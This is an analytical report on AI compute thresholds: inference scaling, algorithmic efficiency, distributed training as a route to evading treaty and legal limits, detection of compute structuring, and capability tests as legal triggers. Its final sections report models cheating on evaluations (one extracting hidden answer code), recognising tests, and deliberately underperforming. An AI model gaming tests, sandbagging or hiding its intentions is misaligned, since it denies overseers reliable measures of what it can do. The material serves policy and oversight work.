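Increasing inference compute tenfold improves a model's performance about as much as increasing its training compute fivefold. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 (the fivefold ratio gives 6 × 10^26). Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

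Estimates of how much training extra inference can replace are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos get 10^26 for nearly the same case, partly because they count a 10,000-fold increase in inference as three orders of magnitude instead of four. They also think that most tasks gain little beyond about 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where up to a million times the inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training.

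Gains level off because more attempts don't help with problems the model never solves. Ord added that tasks that take people a long time or need methodical reasoning benefit most, while more intuitive ones benefit little. The plateau also moves as techniques improve. Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, but pointed out that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

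Cost is a separate limit. A developer pays for training once but pays for extra inference with every answer. By Pistillo and Villalobos' figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for each token it writes, and one trained with 10^26 uses about 10^12. Suppose the smaller model needs 1,000 times its normal inference to match the larger one, and that a normal answer has 1,000 tokens:

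| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Each answer | 10^17 | 10^15 |
| Total after 1 million answers | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Total after 1 billion answers | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Total after 100 billion answers | 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 |

For most commercial purposes, inference is a poor substitute for training. The developer of a mass-market chatbot would lose heavily by using it to avoid the threshold. ChatGPT alone was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. But a company or government that wanted a million very good answers would need about a hundredth of the compute. It might want them for weapons research or for attacking computer networks, which are among the uses that legislators worry about most.

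Ord also points out that heavy inference slows the spread of a dangerous capability. If each task needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Someone who stole the model's weights would still have to pay for the inference. A model that becomes dangerous only with enormous inference is therefore less of a threat at release than an equally capable one that is cheap to run, but the threat grows as chips get cheaper.

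### A lower line for reasoning models

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually heavy inference into the equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the count. Ord sees a serious difficulty with this kind of rule, because a training threshold regulates the model itself, while a count that includes inference would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

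Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 for models in general and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still depend on properties of the model, and a developer knows before release whether it has trained the model to reason at length. He offers the idea tentatively because it is more complicated and loses some of the clarity that made compute attractive as a measure.

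Since he wrote, training models to reason has become standard at the leading laboratories. The exception would now cover most important models, so in practice the proposal would lower the main American threshold a hundredfold. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos already counted nearly 40 organisations with models above 10^24. A regulator could manage that number if the duties were light, but auditing all of them every year would be harder.

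Developers also use inference during training, and the law applies differently to that use. A reasoning model can write solutions, software can check them, and the developer can train the next model on the correct ones. Ord compares this with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself with the help of a slow search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the system to predict the result of the search without running it, which made the search's temporary improvement permanent. DeepMind repeated this process many times.

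This way of working gives a developer a capable model that takes little compute to run, so the limits on extra inference no longer apply. The EU would count much of the work toward its threshold as generating private training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. If laboratories put more of their inference into training, the European threshold will lose less of its meaning than Ord feared, while California's may lose more.

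### No duty attached to inference

Almost nothing in current law depends on how much compute is used for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a voluntary British code, and found that all three base their duties on training compute rather than inference. The comparison leaves out American state laws, but they also use training compute. For example, a large developer in California has to report on risks from internal use only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

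Inference can be measured. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting it and finds that fifteen already have commercial components in use. The big providers record the tokens in every request, including those a reasoning model uses before it answers, because they charge for them. A rule could require them to keep these records and identify customers with exceptionally heavy use, much as banks report large cash payments.

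Such a rule would work only through companies that run models for other people. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state that ran its own, and there are no billing records for someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on private hardware. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on customers' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run does. The rule would be most useful against a customer of a large American or European service, who could otherwise get far more capability out of a model than its training count indicates.

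### Algorithmic progress

Training also becomes more efficient over time, even when no one is trying to avoid a rule. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their 95% interval was five to 14 months, or a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had reached about four a year.

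If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time for a capability to move from 10^26 to 10^25 operations is ln 10 / ln *r* years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |

If the compute required falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when California adopted its threshold in September 2025 would need only 10^25 by about October 2027. At a tenfold annual rate, it would reach that level by September 2026. The tenfold rate is above Epoch's interval but not absurd. Compute fell even faster between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, although two models don't establish a trend and Meta had not designed Llama to minimize compute.

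The estimates differ partly because progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the improvement since 2012 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. A rate measured at the frontier may therefore exaggerate how quickly a small laboratory can catch up on its own, although distillation can make up some of the difference.

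A company's newest model can use less training compute than the one before. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had apparently found that it could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. The company hasn't confirmed the figures, and Epoch expected the next generation to be bigger again. No American rule with a 10^26 threshold was in force at the time, so the decrease looks like a result of ordinary development choices rather than an attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26.

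The effect of falling compute requirements on a fixed threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. They do limited harm if a law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, because leading developers usually use efficiency gains to train more capable models. But if the law is meant to cover any model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold will miss more such models every year, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling while the danger stays the same.

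### When the source is above the line

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that most of these methods start from an existing large model. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, and fine-tuning needs a capable base model. If the original model was above the threshold, its developer has already had to assess it and publish a safety framework, so regulators would at least know that the capability existed.

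This is a good argument for using thresholds as an early warning. New capabilities have often appeared first in expensive models, and the table above suggests that regulators would have one to four years before the same capability could be achieved with a tenth of the compute. They could use that time to prepare defences or lower the threshold.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the later models unregulated. The source's developer assesses the source, not the student, and the source's safety measures don't pass to the student. A company that distils a model can leave out the training that made the teacher refuse dangerous requests. The source can also be below the threshold. R1, the teacher in DeepSeek's experiment, was built on V3, which is well below both the European and the American thresholds. Unless R1 had a larger teacher, as OpenAI alleges, no compute threshold now in law would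 have covered any model in that chain.

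## Models of distributed training and of international compute limits

Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on hardware at several separate sites, does not reduce the number of operations that count towards a legal threshold. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations is above California's threshold however many sites it uses. But distribution could make a run harder to detect. A frontier run has usually needed a building too large to hide, so regulators could look for it even if the developer reported nothing. The studies below use modelling to estimate whether a developer could avoid a rule by spreading out a run, and none describes a developer that did so.

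### Why training normally needs one cluster

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups average their calculated changes to the weights so that all the copies stay identical. Each group must send roughly as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes each, that is 40 GB per step. The fast links in a data centre can carry 3.2 trillion bits per second, enough to move this in a tenth of a second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes working with links of 0.5 to 4 billion bits per second between sites. Sending 40 GB over those would take between 80 seconds and 11 minutes, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

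Low-communication methods reduce the data sent between sites by averaging less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites average the total changes to their copies. The sites can also compress the numbers they send. But the copies drift apart between averages, so the combined model learns less from each operation than it would in a single cluster.

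INTELLECT-1 used this method with up to 112 H100s on three continents, contributed by 30 separate providers. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took one to seven minutes to average their results. The chips were busy 83% of the time across continents, and 96% when all the sites were in the United States.

The largest run of this kind so far is probably Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and software checked that each contribution improved the model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Compression cut the data each participant sent per round from nearly 290 GB to about 2 GB. The table estimates compute as 6 × P × D and uses the paper's own test results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

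| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | One developer's clusters | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

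Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with little more than half the compute. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 scored higher on several other tests. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 compute threshold, which was eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 had used 15 months earlier. At that pace, a public run would reach 10^25 around the start of 2028, though two runs are a weak basis for a trend.

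Post-training is easier to distribute across sites than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate and score answers, which requires little communication between sites. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model across a worldwide network that anyone could join. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they could not tell whether distribution was the cause.

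Large companies also train across sites, for a different reason. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, and they expect more of this because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Such projects are much larger than the volunteer ones. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s, about 140 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Linking a few enormous data centres does not hide the training, since each of them is still easy to see.

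### A model of training in small clusters

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether a well-funded developer could train a frontier-scale model using only clusters too small for a regulator to monitor. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours international limits on AI. The paper tests the strictest proposal Rahman could find, a draft treaty under which countries would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The analysis assumes connections of 100 megabits per second, an ordinary household speed, and a regulator who is actively searching.

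The model first discounts the operations performed for the inefficiency of distribution:

equivalent compute in one data centre = operations performed × η

The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors, each between 0 and 1:

- The first covers the drift between averages. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of steps between averages and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. With 50 steps, this factor is about 0.91.
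- The second covers errors from compressing the data. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
- The third covers the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and matters most in nearly all the runs.
- The fourth applies only if the developer also splits a single copy of the model across several sites.

A further discount, χ, accounts for the limited memory of a small cluster. The model has to fit in that memory, so the developer trains a smaller model on far more text than is ideal. A larger model trained on less text would reach the same quality with less compute.

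The table shows the cheapest way to reach each of four targets. The legal threshold applies to the number of operations performed, which is the equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target | Sites | Operations performed | Equivalent in one data centre | After the discount for model size | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
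| 10^25 | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the draft treaty's training limit for under $2 million, the EU threshold for $31 million and California's for $3.8 billion. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as in one data centre. The cost depends heavily on connection speed, falling to $13 million at 1,000 Mbps and rising to $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps.

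The California figure overstates the cost of breaking the law, because SB 53 counts operations performed, and the 625-site run would already reach two and a half times the threshold for $441 million. The figure also understates the cost of a frontier model. The largest run would cost almost nine times as much as the 625-site run but provide less than twice the useful compute. After both discounts, it is equivalent to about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Newer training methods would make the result much better than GPT-4, and some recent leading models also used less than 10^26 operations. Still, these figures don't fully support Rahman's claim that distributed runs could match current frontier models.

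### Two years of training

The results also depend on how long the developer is willing to train. Rahman allows up to 740 days, using a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When they are high, a developer who starts later with better equipment will overtake one who started early. At current rates the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming that a treaty has slowed yearly growth to 6% for hardware efficiency, 50% for software efficiency and 3% for spending.

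No such treaty exists, so the two-year limit does not fit the European and Californian laws well. In four and a half months, the same chips would perform less than a fifth as many operations as in two years. Rahman says that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the 34-site run would perform only about 7 × 10^24 operations in six months. The developer would need more sites, and efficiency falls as sites are added.

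Rahman also acknowledges assuming that all the sites finish their work at the same time and that the developer has enough text, both of which favour the evader. By the usual formula, the largest run would need more than 200 trillion tokens, over 13 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Other assumptions make evasion look harder than it may be. Covenant-72B compressed its data about nine times as much as Rahman had originally assumed possible, and methods will probably keep improving. The biggest uncertainty is scale. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, but the largest runs in the paper have up to 250 times as many copies. The 10^24 result, which involves two sites, is therefore much more credible than the 10^26 result, which involves thousands of sites.

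### Registering clusters by speed and memory

Rahman mainly proposes registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Every official or proposed reporting threshold he found uses speed alone. Executive Order 14110, for example, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Older chips tend to have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have about three times the memory (4,000 GB versus 1,280 GB), so they can hold a much larger model.

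Under his proposal, a cluster would have to be registered if it exceeded 16 H100s in either respect. The largest model that fits on an unregistered cluster would shrink from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost roughly 50% more.

The extra cost would not deter a company that can afford $31 million. The number of sites matters more, because each site needs people to install and maintain it, any of whom could report it. Rahman therefore proposes combining registration with rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a registry of chips. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and he would extend such rewards to people who report unauthorised training. A chip registry is especially useful against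 distributed training, which needs more chips in total than training in a single data centre. He expects monitoring internet traffic to be much less useful.

Rahman says the memory limit would not burden ordinary researchers, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. But if the limit stays fixed, most universities with a modern AI server would have to register within a few years, because eight B200s exceed 16 H100s in both speed and memory. For the same reason, every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, so a regulator would have noticed the largest public run.

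### Whether thresholds can survive

Dean Ball's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, argued that any law requiring data centres to identify customers above a compute threshold would let evaders know exactly how finely to divide their work. Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating whole developers, also expected distributed training to improve because nearly everyone in AI research wants it to. Large companies need to pool their electricity supplies, universities and start-ups need to pool their chips, and Chinese developers need to make the most of limited hardware.

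Ball was unsure, however, whether training would work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a model together. He was also not very worried about the leading American companies. Training across different owners' hardware has since worked for Covenant-72B, at least at a modest scale.

His argument works better against thresholds for a facility or a customer than against thresholds for a model. SB 53 and the EU AI Act add up a developer's computing operations wherever they take place, so dividing the work does not exempt the developer from either law. Dividing it only makes it harder to prove that the developer filed a false report or failed to file a required one, and neither law has much protection against that even now. Distributed training would do the most damage to a stricter system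 that tried to verify developers' totals.

Kryś and colleagues also doubt that compute will stop mattering. Low-communication training lets a developer use chips differently, but the developer still needs the same number, and the companies with the most chips can adopt the same methods. By Rahman's figures, a distributed developer needs considerably more chips, which makes export controls and chip registries more useful.

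### Dividing a run among cloud providers

For compute structuring, a developer can rent the separate clusters from several cloud providers or under several accounts. The parts of the training run can go one after another, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or at the same time. Structuring in sequence needs no new technology, since developers already save and resume training runs. DiLoCo made structuring in parallel much more practical.

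Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect both. In the first of two stages, the provider classifies each job by its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its chips. It labels a job as training if all three are high, and as possible training if only one or two are. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10^24 or more, because many small jobs can add up to a large one.

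In the second stage, the provider or a regulator adds up the compute used by the customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that run one after another count together, as do simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the jobs' combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and did not test their argument on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that providers verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with each other or a regulator. Providers already keep most of these records but don't share them, and sharing would have to work across the United States, Europe and China. Kryś and colleagues made the same point in 2025 and thought that work on identity checks and monitoring was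 too slow.

Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because, they argue, only a few companies can afford frontier training. But about 80 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a year, so their first stage would also flag many ordinary customers. If five of 1,000 jobs were structured runs, even the 95% accurate classifiers that Ansari describes would raise about 50 false alarms to find them.

The method is weakest against parallel runs that exchange little data. Seferis and Fist thought these unlikely to work at frontier scale, partly because the experiments they cite involved models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B was 72 times larger and sent less than 1% of the usual data per round. Its participants still exchanged data regularly, so a provider might still detect such a run, but it would have to look for much smaller transfers than Seferis and Fist expected.

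The November 2026 export rule treats linked sites as one. This deals with the definition, but someone still has to discover that the sites are linked.

### Where proposed treaties draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four give numerical limits: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (the one Rahman tested), a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming the chips run at 40% of full speed.

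| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | H100s needed to reach the prohibition in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | About 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | About 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | About 80,000 |
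| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | About 80,000 |

A lower limit leaves fewer dangerous activities below it. Scher and colleagues would ban training models as large as those nearly 40 organisations had produced by the end of 2024. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave most current frontier training legal, although developers would need a licence.

But a lower limit requires inspectors to find much smaller facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Inspectors would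 also have more places to check, because there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Satellites could find most sites capable of reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year, and perhaps those capable of 10^26, but not those capable of 10^24. Distributed training makes detection harder because a developer can reach a high limit by combining smaller sites that could each reach only a low limit alone.

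Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as the compute limit falls. Whatever the limit, inspectors who know where a chip is can watch it or, as a last resort, cut its power.

Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the company that owned them, but it had located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. If 8% of those were as fast as H100s and worked together in one place, they could perform 10^27 operations in a year. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would tolerate the inspections, and it leaves out consumer graphics chips.

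### How the limits erode

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could make governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they agreed that they should. Barnett also works at MIRI, and his analysis starts from the same draft treaty. He argues that a compute limit works only if training dangerous models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and more efficient algorithms threaten both.

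Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The higher figure is far above the range from Epoch AI's 2024 study. The table shows how long a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would remain out of reach under a limit of 10^24.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.1 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
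| 1.5 times (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 11 years |

A treaty that did not restrict research might therefore remain effective for only a few years. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would require governments to restrict some research, including research on distributed training. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips. He suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the frontier of AI and interviewing them regularly, but concedes that this would not work once AI systems could do the research.

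A limit that fails even once may be hard to restore. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. No country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of the weights. Barnett therefore wants limits to stop dangerous models from being trained. Controlling their use afterwards would mean monitoring even very small clusters.

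Barnett admits that nobody can say when restraint will become impossible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips, or what level of efficiency, it would take. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early. A sceptic could reply that a danger point nobody can measure would justify acting at any time. But Barnett's immediate proposals are fairly modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology and talk to each other, and most of these steps would help enforce export controls anyway.

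### Countries that leave or never join

A country can also escape a limit lawfully by withdrawing from the agreement. Finke proposes a compute cap that would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The members could then accept those conditions, extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

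The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so with four months' notice members could leave in time to stay ahead. That is short for a treaty, at about the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

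A short notice period makes it easier for a cautious government to join but gives the other members less security. Once free of the cap, a country with 100,000 H100s in working data centres could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

Distributed training matters less for a country outside the treaty than for a member that cheats, because a non-member has no need to hide its data centre. The non-member's main constraint is getting the chips, and supporters of a treaty have a fairly strong case that members could restrict the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that members could track every new chip from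 the factory, refuse to sell to outsiders and, in the worst case, stop production.

The reply depends on which countries join. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign, but Taiwan, home to TSMC, and South Korea, home to two of the three memory makers, would also have to cooperate. If China stayed out, it could keep making its own chips, though far fewer than Nvidia sells. Barnett thinks members could handle a few uncooperative countries through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, unless those countries already had many chips.

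Supply controls don't affect chips that a country already owns, and smugglers have evaded sales bans. The 625-site run in Rahman's model uses 31,250 A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. A country with that many could put them all in one building and avoid the losses from distribution. It could then perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in two years, which is more than two of the four proposed prohibitions allow.

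## Capability tests as the legal trigger

Distillation, better algorithms and heavier inference all weaken a compute threshold by giving a developer more capability for each counted operation. A law could avoid this by regulating models according to what they can do. For example, a law covering any model that can break into well-defended computers would apply whether the developer used 10^24 operations or 10^27, and whether it trained the model from scratch or on another company's outputs. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would face the same duties if they did equally well in tests of dangerous abilities, despite the tenfold difference in their training compute.

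A capability threshold also keeps covering the same capabilities when training gets cheaper, and developers have no easy substitute to switch to. They can honestly get below the threshold only by building a model that lacks the dangerous capability, which is what the legislature wanted. But these advantages depend on measuring capability well enough to decide who owes legal duties.

### What a test score depends on

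To test a model, evaluators must run it inside software called a harness, which gives the model its tasks and tools and controls its memory. They also choose the wording of the instructions, how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a success.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depending on the harness used. Players must work out each game's rules and goal without instructions, and the score compares the number of moves they need with the number people need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's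 hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law covered models that scored above 80%, Astra would be exempt with the Standard harness and covered with OpenAI's, whatever the reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. Changing only the reasoning effort moved the Standard score between 17.5% and 62.7%. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, since the model did better with none than with a little.

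Neither harness is wrong. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms. In July 2026, OpenAI had objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded a model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

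The higher score matters more for a safety law, because someone who wants to misuse a model won't choose software that makes it forget what it has learned. But nobody knows how much a better harness could add. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if outsiders can add anything like that much, a developer could honestly test a model and find it below the threshold, and another company's software could then raise its score above it.

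### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

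| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. The right scoring rule depends on the risk. Cheating doesn't show that a model can write good software, but a model that gets at a test's hidden files has an ability a cybersecurity regulator would care about.

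Even with METR's usual method, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom, compared with four times for American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. The European Commission accepts an error of only 30% in a compute estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Regulators could have used this expert judgement under a law that allowed it, but not under one that set a fixed limit of 40 hours.

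A model can also fall below a legal threshold by chance. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least half of 50 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. It would score below half about one time in five. If the developer could take the test three times, with new tasks each time, and report only the lowest score, it would have about an even chance of avoiding the law. With 500 tasks, the chance of scoring below half on a single attempt falls to about 1%, but long and realistic tasks are expensive to create.

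### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In experiments published in 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that some models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that they would lose some of their abilities if they scored high. The situations were artificial, so the experiments don't show how often models underperform on purpose.

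Evaluators can look for this in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to that reasoning, and METR approved of the company's practice of not training against it, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also warned that if future models misbehave much less, this could be because they have learned to evade detection. To rule this out, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which they don't usually get before a release. OpenAI also set the terms of METR's access, including a right to review the published report, and METR says readers should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

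A high score is better evidence of a model's capability than a low score is of its absence. Solving a hard task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it can do because the harness was poor, or because it refused or held back.

### How companies handle doubtful results

The largest developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two, High and Critical. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. No test could cover all of these abilities, and words such as "many" are open to interpretation.

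OpenAI deals with the uncertainty by classifying models as a precaution. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it classified Astra at that level. This approach suits the evidence because it does not treat a low or unclear score as proof of safety. But OpenAI decides for itself what follows from a classification. If crossing the threshold brought annual audits and fines, a developer would have more reason to conclude that it could rule out the danger.

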